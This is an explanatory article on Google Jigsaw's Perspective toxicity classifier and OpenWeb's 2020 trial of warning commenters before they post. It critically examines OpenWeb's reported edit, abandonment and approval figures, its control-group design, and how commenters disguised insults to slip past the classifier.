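# Google Jigsaw and OpenWeb's trial of warning commenters before they post

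## How a toxicity score becomes a warning to the commenter

Perspective is a free service that scores text for how likely readers are to find it toxic. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in February 2017 and offered it to publishers struggling with long queues of comments. Some websites also used it to warn commenters. When a reader submitted a comment with a high score, the site showed a message asking them to reconsider before the comment went up. OpenWeb, a company that runs comment sections for publishers, held the best-known trial of these messages from May to July 2020. According to its press release, *Can machines change human behavior?* (2020), the trial covered nearly half a million comments and 50,000 users on sites including AOL, Newsweek and Sky Sports.

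*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces Perspective to a meeting between Jigsaw's researchers and women whom the Gamergate harassment campaign had tried to silence. Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, already suggested that publishers might show commenters how toxic their words could seem as they typed. Jigsaw calls this authorship feedback, and OpenWeb calls its own version Real-time Feedback. The message is a nudge, a term from behavioural science for a prompt that steers people but leaves the choice to them, so the writer can still submit the comment unchanged.

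Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw cites advances in AI, falling demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and its own move to new challenges. It stopped accepting new requests after February 2026 and offers sites no direct help switching to a replacement. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw also retrained the model over the years without letting users keep a fixed version, so scores from different years may not match. They have saved scores for 5.9 million texts. After December, old scores will survive only where someone saved them, and nobody will be able to recompute the ones that triggered OpenWeb's warnings. A Tel Aviv court has also appointed a receiver for OpenWeb over a $20 million debt, according to Globes' *Court appoints receiver for OpenWeb* (2026).

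### What a score of 0.8 means

Jigsaw's *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". A computer cannot apply that definition directly, so Jigsaw collected human ratings for the computer to imitate. Rieder and Skop describe how crowd workers rated comments for the first model on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". Some of the comments came from the talk pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. At least ten workers rated each comment, without seeing the conversation around it.

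Jigsaw later described a simpler procedure in its developer documentation, parts of which survive in ModsysML's *Google*, a guide for programmers. Three to ten raters mark a comment as toxic or not, and the share who mark it toxic becomes its label. If six of ten raters do so, the label is 0.6. A neural network then learns from labeled comments (hundreds of thousands at launch, millions later) to predict the label from the text alone, so it can score a comment that nobody has rated from 0 to 1.

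A score of 0.8 means that roughly eight in ten readers would be expected to call the comment toxic. It does not measure how bad the comment is, so a mild insult that everyone recognises as rude can outscore something vile in polite words. Cj Adams, Perspective's product manager, made this point in a podcast interview, Community Signal's *Machine Learning by Communities, for Communities*, describing the score as the probability that a text resembles others that people have called toxic. In a journalist's test in MIT Technology Review's *It's Easy to Slip Toxic Language Past Alphabet's Toxic-Comment Detector* (2017), "Trump sucks" scored 96% and "The Holocaust never happened" scored 21%.

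Even reading a score of 0.8 as an eight-in-ten chance that a comment is toxic needs some caution. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw normalised its scores against a collection in which half the comments were toxic, and few comment sections have that mix. With an even mix, 0.8 corresponds to odds of four to one that a comment is toxic. If only one comment in ten on a real site is toxic, the odds before considering the text are one to nine, and the same evidence raises them to four to nine, or a probability of about 31%. This calculation treats toxicity as a yes-or-no matter and assumes the normalisation works as described, so the figure only illustrates the direction of the error.

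The published definition of toxicity also doesn't match the instructions given to raters. Under the definition, a comment must be rude or unreasonable and also likely to drive someone away. The instructions, as Hartmann and colleagues read them, required only one of the two, so a rater could mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone. In the survey behind *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way about 85% of the comments. A middling score can therefore mean that the model is unsure or that readers are split over the comment, and the score alone doesn't show which.

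### From the score to the message

Perspective only returns a score, and each site decides what to do with it. The Coral Project, started in 2015 by the Mozilla Foundation, the New York Times and the Washington Post (News Co/Lab, *Building news savvy*), built one of the early warning systems. The Coral Project (2017) announced it as Toxic Comments, an optional plugin for Talk, its open-source commenting software.

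Suppose a reader of a site with the plugin typed "Only an idiot would vote for this" and pressed submit. Talk sent the text to Perspective and waited for a score. The Coral Project's settings page, *talk-plugin-toxic-comments*, gives a default limit of 300 milliseconds, after which Talk skipped the check. If a score came back in time, Talk compared it with a threshold that the site had chosen. The default was 0.8, according to The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*. A comment below the threshold got no warning. If this one scored 0.9 (an invented figure), the reader saw a message that the comment might break the site's guidelines, with one chance to reword it or submit it anyway.

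Suppose the reader changed the comment to "I can't see why anyone would vote for this" and the new version scored 0.2. It would then appear on the page normally. If the revised comment still exceeded the threshold, or the reader submitted the original unchanged, Coral's system held it in a queue, where a human moderator saw the score and accepted or rejected the comment. This delayed publication, but a false alarm did not block a comment permanently if the moderator recognised the mistake.

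The Coral Project said it allowed only one chance per comment because this made the system harder to game. With unlimited attempts, a writer could add dots or swap letters in a swear word until the warning stopped appearing, then publish the insult nearly intact. In Coral's own demonstration, a commenter put full stops inside a swear word and the comment went to the moderator's queue. A single attempt gives the writer little to learn from, but the limit applied to each comment, so a determined person could presumably start a new one.

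The commenter never saw the 0.9 score, only the message it triggered. This was the normal arrangement, and Coral likewise showed scores only to moderators. But Jigsaw's public demonstration on Perspective's website gave a percentage for any sentence typed into a box, and many people mistook that box for the product. Adams conceded to Community Signal that this had caused misunderstanding. The word "toxicity" had worked well for raters, who tended to agree about it because it drew their attention to how a thing was said. Adams said it was a terrible word to use in a message to a commenter. The better messages pointed to the community guidelines and gave the commenter the benefit of the doubt.

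A mistaken warning also does less harm than a mistaken rejection, because it irritates the writer and perhaps delays the comment but doesn't block it. Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective, recommended against automated moderation because the models made too many errors. Andrew Losowsky, who led Coral, told Rieder and Skop that showing commenters the result also made the site's use of AI visible to the people it affected and gave them a chance to improve their behaviour before a moderator stepped in.

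The threshold determines how many people get a warning, and for what. A high threshold spares more innocent writers but lets more abuse through without a warning. Adams said that sites usually set it very high for these messages, above 0.9 or so, which is higher than Coral's 0.8. But 0.8 on the ordinary toxicity model is a different bar from 0.8 on "severe toxicity", a variant that Jigsaw built to pick out very toxic language and that Coral's settings page later listed as the default. Subject matter also affects which comments get warnings. Adams mentioned sports fans, who like to talk about crushing and killing the other team. Two sites that report what their warned commenters did may therefore be describing quite different comments.

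### What people do next, and what the warning changes

Someone who has just seen a nudge can edit the comment, submit it unchanged, or leave without posting. The edit rate is the share who edit, and the abandonment rate is the share who leave. The site can easily collect both by logging what happens after each nudge. Neither rate measures the nudge's effect, because some of those people might have edited or left without it.

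Jigsaw had an encouraging early example in the online game League of Legends. Rieder and Skop report that 92% of players changed their behaviour after automated warnings about sexist or abusive remarks, but that figure alone doesn't show how many would have calmed down without a warning.

Testing the warning's effect requires a control group of people who write under the same conditions but never see it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a site takes 200 writers whose comments have just scored above its toxicity threshold, all of them plainly uncivil. It randomly assigns 100 writers to see the warning and 100 to have their comments published immediately. The site has no moderation queue, and everyone can edit or delete a comment for five minutes after first pressing submit. A moderator who does not know which writers saw the warning then reads the comments that remain.

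| After five minutes | Nudged (100 writers) | Control (100 writers) |
|---|---|---|
| Edited, now civil | 14 | 4 |
| Edited, still uncivil | 16 | 8 |
| Withdrawn or deleted | 10 | 3 |
| Unchanged | 60 | 85 |

Of the commenters who were warned, 30% edited their comment and 10% abandoned it. The combined 40% overstates the warning's effect, because 15% of the control group also edited or abandoned their comments after rereading them, with no warning. More than half of the edits in the nudged group also didn't make the comment more civil, since the writer only fixed a typo or put an asterisk in a swear word. Counting only comments that became civil or were abandoned, the total is 24 in every hundred for the nudged group and 7 for the control group, so the effect of the nudge is 17 comments in every hundred.

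A high response rate does not guarantee an effect. If the control group had also reached 24, the effect would have been zero, even with the same edit and abandonment rates in the nudged group.

On a site that locks comments at submission, the control group can't edit, which removes one uncertainty about the warning's effect. Others remain, because an edit can be cosmetic, a commenter who leaves may return in an hour with another comment, and moderators might have removed some of the offending comments anyway. Whether a withdrawn comment counts as a success is also a matter of judgment, since the site may have lost someone with something to say along with the insult.

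Choosing at random who sees the warning matters as much as having figures for people who don't see it. Comparing warned commenters with everyone else on the site would compare people who had just written something harsh with people who had not. Comparing the site before and after the warning was introduced avoids that problem, but other things may have changed in the meantime, such as the news or the number of moderators on duty. Patrick O'Keefe, the host of Community Signal, had for years run a simple version in a small online community, using a list of banned words instead of machine learning, and roughly estimated that removals for profanity fell by more than 90% from before to after. With so large a drop, and a filter that pointed to the exact word, it is hard to believe the message had no effect. Smaller changes in larger, busier comment sections are much harder to attribute to the message.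 OpenWeb's best-known figures, 34% of warned commenters editing and 12% giving up, are response rates, and measuring the warning's effect requires the same figures for people who saw no warning.

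## What OpenWeb tested in 2020 and what it reported

OpenWeb's trial included people who saw no warning. Besides AOL, Newsweek and Sky Sports, the sites included Salon and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. OpenWeb analysed more than 400,000 comments, or roughly eight for each of the 50,000 users. In the company's case study, *OpenWeb tests the impact of “nudges” in online discussions*, Simon writes that OpenWeb chose sites with different audiences, subjects and levels of activity to limit selection bias, the risk that an unusual set of sites would skew the results.

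Users in Group A saw the nudges and users in Group B, the control group, did not. According to Simon, the groups used 50% of the publishers' traffic as their base, which could mean half the traffic for each group or half for the two together. Simon doesn't say how the company assigned users to the groups.

OpenWeb set out three hypotheses. The first was that a nudge can change what people do in real time, which it tested by counting what people did after seeing the message. The second was that nudged users change for the better, which it tested by comparing the two groups. The third was that these individual changes together improve the health of the community, for which it looked at approval and safety rates across whole comment sections.

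### The messages

When a user pressed submit, OpenWeb's software checked the comment using Perspective's scores and the company's own moderation algorithm. Ordinarily the system either rejected a suspect comment automatically or sent it to a human moderator. In Group A, the writer first saw a message and could then edit the comment or post it anyway, though the system could still reject it. Users got one chance to edit each comment, as on sites using Coral's plugin.

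OpenWeb wrote two messages for comments facing automatic rejection and two for comments facing human review. In each pair, one message used positive motivation and the other gave direct negative feedback. Malay Mail's *Can artificial intelligence encourage good behaviour among internet users?* (2020) quotes two of the prompts, "Let's keep the conversation civil. Please remove any inappropriate language from your comment." and "Some members of the community may find your comment offensive. Try again?"

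The company adjusted the wording during the trial in response to users' behavior. Simon reports that clear feedback with a clear request raised the probability of users taking action by 10% to 20%, but doesn't give results for individual messages. The published response rates therefore combine results for encouraging and critical messages, including early and late versions of each.

OpenWeb was releasing the feature to customers while the trial was still running. In a press release on 24 June announcing its change of name from Spot.IM, OpenWeb (2020) said that real-time feedback would reach its partners over the coming weeks. It had just launched a related set of features called Clarity Mode. Goldberg explains in *Clarity Mode* that these told users when the system had rejected their comment or put it in a queue, and emailed them if a moderator later changed the decision. By default, the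 system also automatically suspended users from a conversation after three rejections there, which could happen to someone who kept resubmitting the same insult.

After a few weeks of testing on thousands of conversations, Goldberg, then OpenWeb's senior vice-president of product, wrote in the same release note that the "vast majority" of nudged users changed their comment into a more positive contribution. In the results OpenWeb published in September, about a third of nudged users edited their comments, and not all of those edits were improvements.

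### What happened after 1,000 nudges

Simon reports percentages but not the total number of nudges. Applied to 1,000 nudges, and treating each as one person's response, the percentages give these figures:

| Response | Out of 1,000 nudges |
|---|---|
| Edited, and immediately permissible | 184 |
| Edited, but still rejected automatically | 156 |
| Posted unchanged | 360 |
| Left without editing or commenting further | 120 |
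| Reposted | 180 |

The two rows for edits add up to 340, the 34% in OpenWeb's headline. Of those who edited, 54% produced a comment that OpenWeb called immediately permissible. This means the system published the new version at once or sent it to a human moderator, rather than rejecting it automatically. The moderator could still reject it. Simon doesn't say how many were published at once and how many went to a moderator, so the number of edited comments that other readers saw could be well below 184.

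In an undated *Product Perspective* post, Goldberg puts the share of editing users whose comments OpenWeb then published at 55% to 65%, which seems to be a stricter measure. Goldberg doesn't say which sites or dates the range covers. It may come from a different stage of testing, or Goldberg may have been describing the same kind of result more loosely.

More people posted the original comment (36%) than edited it (34%). Another 18% reposted, which Simon describes as testing the feature by refreshing the page or submitting the comment as a reply to somebody else's. If those people were mostly trying the same text again, about 54% of nudges led to another attempt to publish the original words. The remaining 12% left. Simon counts people as having left only if they neither edited the comment nor tried to comment further, but doesn't say how long OpenWeb waited before counting them.

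### How people changed their comments

The permissible share doesn't show how writers changed their comments, so OpenWeb hand-coded a random sample of several hundred edited comments, comparing the text before and after the nudge. The coders sorted the edits into seven categories, six of which Simon describes. Some writers removed the offensive part, replaced it with something milder, or rewrote the whole comment. Others disguised the offending word, used the space to complain about the warning, or changed the wrong part of the comment, probably because they hadn't understood what was wrong with it.

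According to OpenWeb, 45% of edits removed or replaced the toxic element, and another 8% reshaped the whole comment. Malay Mail adds that 25.8% of users tried to trick the algorithm and close to 30% deleted the offensive text. These two figures must be shares of the people who edited, since they add up to more than the 34% of nudged users who did so. If so, deletion was about twice as common as replacement, which would make up the remaining 15% or so of the 45%.

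At those rates, about 153 of the 340 edits in the example would remove or replace the toxic element, 88 would disguise it and 27 would rewrite the comment completely. The other 72 or so include complaints about the warning and edits to the wrong part of the comment.

Removals were typically small. One user who had written "obama is a pos liar" ("pos" is short for "piece of shit") deleted "pos". The revised comment still called Obama and "the rest of them" liars. A nudge of this kind changes how a person expresses an opinion without changing the opinion itself, which is roughly what OpenWeb said it wanted.

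In one example of evasion, a user changed "The Bstrd will never be touched!" to "The b s t r d will never be touched!" The first spelling already left out the vowels, so the user may have been trying to get past a filter even before the nudge appeared. Malay Mail describes deliberate misspellings as another common trick.

Complete rewrites could be just as hostile as the originals. In Simon's example, a user first wrote "Screw you, you low life scum sucking bitch," then changed it after the nudge to "Waters you're headed to hell!!" The user removed the obscenity, but the sentiment barely changed. OpenWeb's coding scheme counts this as reshaping the comment, a category based on how much the writer changed, not on whether the result was civil.

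The hand-coded categories and the permissible share measure different things, though the numbers are close (45% and 8% add up to 53%, against 54% permissible). A coder looked at what the writer had changed, whereas the permissible share depended on the moderation system's response to the new text. A disguised swear word that the system failed to detect would count as permissible, and a sincere attempt at politeness could still fail the check.

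### Comparing the two groups

Simon brings in the control group only for broader measures of users' behaviour. These cover everything people in each group did on the site during the trial, including comments that never triggered a warning.

| Measure | What it counts | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Users' approval rate | Approved comments divided by all comments submitted | 2%–4% higher in the nudged group |
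| Users' retention rate | Likelihood of returning over time | 3.25% higher on average, with a cumulative increase of 26% |
| Users' engagement rate | Active users divided by all users | 0.6% higher in the nudged group |
| Community approval rate | Approved comments divided by all comments, across the community | Up 2.5%–4.5% |
| Community safety rate | Views of good comments divided by views of all comments | Up 5%–6% |

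The differences in approval are much smaller than the edit rate, partly because most comments in an ordinary discussion need no correction. If, for example, moderators and software approved 800 of every 1,000 comments in the control group, a rate 2% to 4% higher would mean 816 to 832 approvals per 1,000 in the nudged group. The range would be 820 to 840 if Simon meant percentage points, which is unclear from the case study.

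OpenWeb reports that users who received the feedback returned at a slightly higher rate. Retention matters commercially as well as socially, since a nudge that improved the discussion by driving people away would be bad for a publisher's business. Salon told the Wall Street Journal, in a remark OpenWeb later republished, that civil comments encourage readers to engage, which gives the site more chances to show them advertisements or sell them subscriptions.

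The two retention figures are harder to reconcile. Simon doesn't explain how the cumulative 26% was calculated, but it is exactly eight times the average difference of 3.25%, so it may be the sum of that average over eight periods, perhaps weeks. If so, the typical difference in any one period would still be 3.25%, and the 26% would not mean that nudged users were 26% more likely to be coming back by the end of the trial.

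Simon reports that approval and safety rose across the community as a whole, but engagement did not. OpenWeb used the safety rate to track how often people saw comments that moderators later removed for breaking the rules. In another post, *Product Perspective*, Goldberg explains that the company weights each comment by the number of times people saw it. If users see comments 1,000 times, and 50 of those views are of comments that moderators later remove, safety is 95%. An insult that stays up for an hour at the top of a popular thread therefore lowers the figure more than one removed after two people have read it.

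Goldberg multiplies safety by the approval rate to get what OpenWeb calls its Quality Score. The score combines them because either one is easy to raise at the other's expense. A site could get perfect safety by rejecting every comment, or a perfect approval rate by accepting every comment, however unpleasant its discussions became. It is harder to raise both at once just by making the filter stricter or looser.

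Goldberg puts the network's benchmark for safety at around 95%. From 95%, a 5% relative increase would bring the rate to 99.75%, and a 6% increase would take it above 100%. Presumably the trial sites started lower, or the increase was calculated differently. Simon doesn't give the starting rates or say whether the community figures compare sites with their own past or with discussions where nobody saw a nudge.

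OpenWeb's most prominent claim about overall improvement was a "12.5% lift in civil and thoughtful comments being published". Simon lists it first among the findings on whether users change for the better, and OpenWeb repeated it in the highlights of its press release. Neither document shows how the company calculated it. The figure is much larger than any of the approval figures. It also differs from the share of nudged comments that people improved, which was 184 of 1,000 in the 1,000-nudge example if "immediately permissible" counts as improved.

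### The follow-up in January 2021

After the trial, OpenWeb began rolling out the nudges to its entire network, and it published new response rates a few months later. In *Quality on the Open Web is on the Rise Thanks to "Nudges"*, Lang first follows the original publishers from May 2020 to January 2021. Lang reports that a growing share of nudged users edited their comments over that period, and a growing share of comments were published. Fewer people ignored the message or reposted, and more left the conversation.

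Lang also reports that more than 1.9 million comments triggered a nudge in January 2021 across a much larger group of 41 publishers.

| Response to the nudge | 2020 trial | January 2021 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | 34% | 33% | −1 |
| Posted anyway | 36% | 30% | −6 |
| Left | 12% | 21% | +9 |
| Reposted | 18% | 16% | −2 |

Abandonment changed most, rising by three-quarters from 12% to 21%, while the edit rate hardly moved. Lang says the share of commenters who posted anyway fell by 20%, but a fall from 36% to 30% is about 17%. At the January rates, roughly 400,000 of the 1.9 million nudges ended with the commenter leaving, about as many as there were comments in the original trial.

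The edits got slightly better by OpenWeb's standard. The system classed 58% of them as immediately permissible, compared with 54% in the trial. For every 1,000 nudges, that means about 191 permissible edits, up from 184, and 139 that the system still rejected automatically, down from 156. The gain of seven permissible edits is small compared with the 90 additional people who left.

Editing had become more common at the original sites, but the rate across all 41 was a point below the trial's, so the newly added sites presumably had lower edit rates. They may have attracted different commenters or had different rules. January was also an unusual month for American news sites. OpenWeb said the approval rate across its network fell by 9% on 6 and 7 January, during the storming of the US Capitol and its aftermath. Its survey score for the quality of conversations fell by 23% from the previous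 week's average.

Lang interprets the higher abandonment rate as a good sign, arguing that the nudge curbs outbursts and that the extra friction deters trolls, spammers and people having a bad day. Some of those who left may well fit that description, but people who thought the warning was mistaken and couldn't be bothered to argue with it would look the same in the data. Lang acknowledges that OpenWeb needed to assess users' intent to interpret the results more accurately, and proposes further analysis of the edits and surveys of users.

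## How the results were presented and how strong they are

In September 2020 OpenWeb published the trial both as Simon's case study and as a much shorter press release. The release gives the 34% of nudged commenters who edited, three figures about those editors, and the 12.5% increase in civil comments. OpenWeb left out the 36% who posted their comment unchanged, the 18% who reposted and the 12% who left. It wasn't hiding them, since the release links to the case study, where Simon gives all four responses. But OpenWeb also left out the control group and the approval and retention figures that came from it, so the unexplained 12.5% is the release's only measure of the overall effect.

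Jigsaw used an even narrower selection. In its February 2021 announcement that Perspective was processing 500 million requests a day, Jigsaw (2021) reported that 44.7% of the commenters who edited had replaced or removed offensive words, and 7.6% had rewritten the whole comment. Jigsaw made clear that these were shares of editors but didn't give the edit rate, so readers couldn't work out the shares of everyone nudged. Together they come to 52.3% of the 34% who edited, or about 18% of everyone nudged. Just above these figures, the announcement reports that 40% of users at the newspaper publisher McClatchy changed their comment. The comparable OpenWeb figure is the 34% who edited, not the similar-looking 44.7%.

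The confusion spread to the press. A photo caption in Inquirer Technology's *Can artificial intelligence encourage good behavior among internet users?* (2020), a news agency story, says that nearly 30% of internet users modified potentially offensive comments after a nudge. The story itself gives 34% for that, and uses "close to 30%" for the users who deleted the offensive text. If the second figure is a share of the users who edited their comments, as it appears to be, only about 10% of everyone nudged deleted the offensive text. The story was otherwise more complete than OpenWeb's release, since it included the 36% who posted anyway and the people who tried to trick the algorithm.

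| Published figure | Share of those who edited | Share of everyone nudged |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced or removed offensive words (Jigsaw) | 44.7% | 15.2% |
| Rewrote the comment (Jigsaw) | 7.6% | 2.6% |
| Made it immediately permissible (OpenWeb) | 54% | 18.4% |
| Deleted offensive text (Inquirer Technology) | Close to 30%, apparently | About 10% |
| Tried to trick the algorithm (Inquirer Technology) | 25.8%, apparently | 8.8% |

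The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, used the study as design guidance for other platforms. ADL's *Posting Content and Comments*, written with the free-expression group PEN America, describes how a warning works in almost the same words as OpenWeb's case study. The only entry under "Advantages" is OpenWeb's sentence about nudges being a known theory in behavioural science, with a footnote to a PEN America report. *Posting Content and Comments* cites the case study but gives none of its results.

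ADL lists two drawbacks: some people will game the filter, and a badly implemented warning may hinder free expression. It quotes Goldberg as saying that OpenWeb saw some gaming, "but not as much as we thought". If the 25.8% is a share of the commenters who edited their comments, about one warning in eleven led to an attempt to game the filter.

### Checking the numbers

The 400,000 comments in the trial include those that never triggered a nudge. Simon doesn't say how many did, so the response rates could be based on 5,000 nudges or 50,000.

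It is also unclear whether the 34% is a share of people or of comments. Simon writes about users, while Lang mixes the units, counting 1.9 million nudged comments and then reporting the percentage of users who edited. The two shares can differ because one user can trigger several nudges and respond differently each time. Suppose 100 people get one nudge each and 40 of them edit, while ten others get ten nudges each and never edit. Then 36% of the people edited, but only 20% of the nudges led to an edit. Repeat offenders may well respond less. In Twitter's trial of a similar prompt, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, found that people became more likely to send a tweet unchanged as they saw more prompts.

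The 12.5% lift can't be derived from anything else OpenWeb published. If "civil and thoughtful" means approved, and the nudged group's approval rate was 2% to 4% higher, that group would have had to submit 8% to 10% more comments than a control group of the same size. Simon doesn't give comment counts. The share of users who were active rose by only 0.6%, so nearly all the extra comments would have to come from active users writing more. That's possible, but OpenWeb may instead have counted something narrower, such as suspect comments that ended up being published. Without a definition of "civil and thoughtful", the figure isn't usable as evidence.

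Lang reported a 20% fall in the share of people who posted anyway, but the correct figure is 17%. Lang seems to have divided the six-point drop by the new figure of 30% instead of the old 36%. Lang calculated the other three changes correctly. The 26% "cumulative" gain in retention is more misleading than this error because it makes a small effect look large. It is probably a sum of smaller differences.

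### Why approval can rise without more civility

The higher approval rate in the nudged group is OpenWeb's best evidence that the nudge had an effect, because it comes from a comparison with people who saw no message. But some of the improvement would come just from giving people in Group A a second try at a comment the system had already marked as suspect, since people in Group B got only one try.

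Suppose a site would approve 800 of every 1,000 comments without nudges, and that nudges appear on 100 of the 200 it would reject. At the trial's rates, about 18 of those 100 would become permissible after an edit, and 12 would never be posted because the writer leaves. If the site approves all 18 and doesn't count abandoned comments as submitted, it approves 818 of 988, or 82.8%. That is a relative increase of 3.5%, within Simon's range of 2% to 4%. The 12 departures alone would raise the rate from 80% to 81%, even with no additional comments approved.

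This calculation partly supports OpenWeb, since the response rates and the approval figures could both be right if roughly one comment in ten triggered a nudge. (It ignores reposts, which would add to the number of submissions.) But approval could rise by this much even if nobody's later comments became any more civil, so the immediate impact could be little more than the result of giving commenters a second try. Simon says OpenWeb needs to keep analysing the data to see whether the changes last, and in the same sentence says the immediate impact "proves the effectiveness of moderation and quality tools".

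The second try also lets people disguise an insult. About 54 of every 100 edits passed the automatic check, and about 26 of every 100 were attempts to trick it. If every trick worked, they would make up nearly half of the edits that passed. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) showed that small misspellings could give a highly toxic phrase as low a score as a harmless one. OpenWeb used other checks besides Perspective, so it presumably caught some of the disguises.

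Jigsaw responded to this weakness. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, present a model that is harder to fool with odd spellings because it reads text byte by byte instead of using a fixed vocabulary. They report better results against such attacks but describe the work as "ongoing". OpenWeb's trial took place before that model came out, so the same tricks might have worked less often a few years later.

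A broader difficulty is that OpenWeb's moderation system, of which Perspective was one part, both triggered the nudge and evaluated the edited comment. In *RECAST*, Wright and colleagues (2021) show that a toxicity model's scores can diverge from people's judgments when writers edit to lower the score. They asked 50 people to tone down comments from Wikipedia and Twitter. Each person edited four comments in an ordinary text editor, then four with a tool that displayed a live toxicity score and suggested milder words. The model still classified 9.9% of the comments edited without the tool as toxic, but only 2.4% of those edited with it. Human raters, however, generally found the comments edited without the tool less toxic.

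One participant tested the tool with "I genuinely hope you just don't wake up tomorrow" and got a toxicity score of 2%.

OpenWeb's commenters had no live score or suggested words and got only one attempt, so they had much less opportunity to tune their comments to the model. However, they were editing their own comments, and some of them wanted to keep the insult. Wright and colleagues' experiment is a reason to distrust "immediately permissible" as a measure of civility, but we can't tell from it how wrong the measure was in OpenWeb's case.

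OpenWeb's hand-coded sample is a better answer to this objection. A little over half of the edits in it removed or replaced the offensive part or reshaped the comment. Simon also published examples that reflected badly on the product, including the disguised swear word and the hostile rewrite. But Simon doesn't say whether more than one person coded each comment, or how often coders agreed. The sample was only "hundreds" of edits. If it was 300, the 44.7% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. There was also no equivalent sample from the control group, so the coding shows what people did with their second try but not how they would have written without the nudge.

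### How much weight the control group can bear

OpenWeb's varied choice of publishers makes the results more likely to hold on other sites, but it doesn't make the people in Group A comparable to those in Group B. Random assignment would do that. OpenWeb may well have assigned people at random, since a company that can split its traffic in half has little reason not to, but Simon doesn't say whether it did.

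Simon's description of Group A as "users that received the feedback" is also ambiguous. It seems more likely to mean everyone who would have seen a nudge if they had triggered one. In that case, the group averages include many people who never saw the message, and the effect on those who did would be larger than the reported 2% to 4%. Taken literally, the description means that everyone in Group A had written at least one suspect comment, while Group B could include people who never wrote any. Group A would then look worse from the start, which would make its higher approval rate more impressive.

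People in the two groups could also have influenced each other if they commented on the same articles. Someone in Group B who replied to a comment that a nudge had softened might write a milder reply. That would narrow the difference between the groups, so OpenWeb could have underestimated the effect for this reason too.

Simon gives no margins of error, and calls the improvement in conversations "significant" without reporting a statistical test. A rough calculation suggests chance alone probably doesn't explain the approval result. If each group had 25,000 people and an approval rate of about 80%, and if, pessimistically, all of one person's comments got the same decision, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 0.7 percentage points. A 2% to 4% relative increase would be 1.6 to 3.2 points. A few people who comment hundreds of times would widen the margin.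 The evidence for a difference in engagement is much weaker. If half of all users were active, the margin would be about 0.9 points, more than the reported difference of 0.6%.

Suspensions could also explain the retention figure. If OpenWeb was suspending people on the trial sites for repeated rejections, those who edited after a nudge would have had fewer rejections and so fewer suspensions. Some of them might have come back more often only because they hadn't been suspended.

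Both companies had an interest in a good result, because OpenWeb was selling the feature to publishers and Jigsaw wanted more sites to use Perspective. In OpenWeb's press release, Jigsaw's chief executive, Jared Cohen, said the study showed how Perspective could deliver "measurable improvements in reducing toxicity". Neither company mentions an outside researcher checking the data. The companies' interest makes the missing details matter more, though it doesn't make the figures wrong. The Twitter study had three authors, two of whom worked for Twitter, but it included the group sizes, the number of prompts and the standard errors. More than a year after OpenWeb's case study, Katsaros and colleagues wrote that no platform using such prompts had shared detailed findings about how well they worked.

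In the January 2021 follow-up, the edit rate was 33% on 1.9 million nudges across 41 publishers. This makes it very unlikely that the trial's 34% was a fluke, and it addresses the possible criticism that the original publishers were unusual. But Lang reports no control group for that month, so the follow-up supports the finding about how people respond to the message but doesn't retest whether the message helps.

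### The comments that nobody sees

A nudge can also make someone give up on an acceptable comment. OpenWeb's approval rate doesn't measure this loss and may even rise because of it. Lang thinks the people who leave are mostly trolls, spammers and people having a bad day.

Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms*, give some reason to doubt that. They held workshops with 18 people, including online moderators, experts on cyberbullying and people who had sent toxic messages they later regretted. The participants discussed an imaginary phone keyboard that would warn people as they typed a toxic message. They thought it might help people who were angry or didn't realise their words were hurtful, but expected determined abusers to ignore it. One expert thought a warning might even "spur you to do more". If they are right, the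 people who leave after a nudge may be more hesitant and less malicious than Lang supposes. These are opinions about an imaginary product, but Lang has no data on why people left either.

The number of acceptable comments that disappear depends partly on how often the warning is wrong. For clearly toxic text, the evidence on Perspective's accuracy is fairly good. Lees and colleagues tested the English model that preceded theirs on comments from Perspective's own traffic that people had labeled. It scored 0.974 out of 1 at telling toxic comments from the rest. This was Jigsaw's own evaluation, and the score doesn't show how many warnings would be wrong at a given threshold. Twitter measured that more directly for its own classifier, and human annotators judged that 5% of the tweets it flagged were not toxic.

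If OpenWeb's system was as accurate as Twitter's, 95,000 of the 1.9 million nudges in January 2021 would have been mistaken. If 21% of those writers left, the same rate as for everyone else, about 20,000 acceptable comments would have disappeared that month. The number might be lower, because people who know they have done nothing wrong might be more inclined to post anyway, or higher, because the warning might offend them more. OpenWeb could have estimated it by having people read a sample of the abandoned comments, but its published coding covered only edited ones.

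Some kinds of comments are also more likely to be wrongly flagged than others. When Hosseini and colleagues changed "you're an idiot" to "you're not an idiot" at the end of a sentence, the toxicity score fell only from 84% to 73%. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw's own early tests showed high toxicity scores for "I am a gay man", and later research found that Perspective disproportionately flagged African-American English and slurs reclaimed by the groups they target. People who write this way would see more mistaken warnings and have more occasions to give up on posting.

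An expert in Warner and colleagues' study pointed out that calling a friend a "bitch" is very different from saying it to a stranger. Perspective scored the text without information about who was talking to whom.

Hartmann and colleagues caution that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that this doesn't make it worse than competitors that nobody can inspect. Some of their most damaging evidence also comes from tasks Perspective wasn't built for. For example, it matched human judgments of political incivility poorly at every threshold on tweets by members of the US Congress. That result matters less for OpenWeb, which was looking for comments that broke a site's rules.

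In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) criticised Jigsaw for retraining Perspective without announcing it. They took about 100,000 short texts that other researchers had scored with Perspective before September 2020 and scored them again in February 2023. The number scoring above 0.5 for toxicity fell from about 22,000 to about 12,000. The texts were snippets from web pages, so scores for reader comments might have changed by a different amount. But a site that kept the same threshold throughout could have ended up warning far fewer people.

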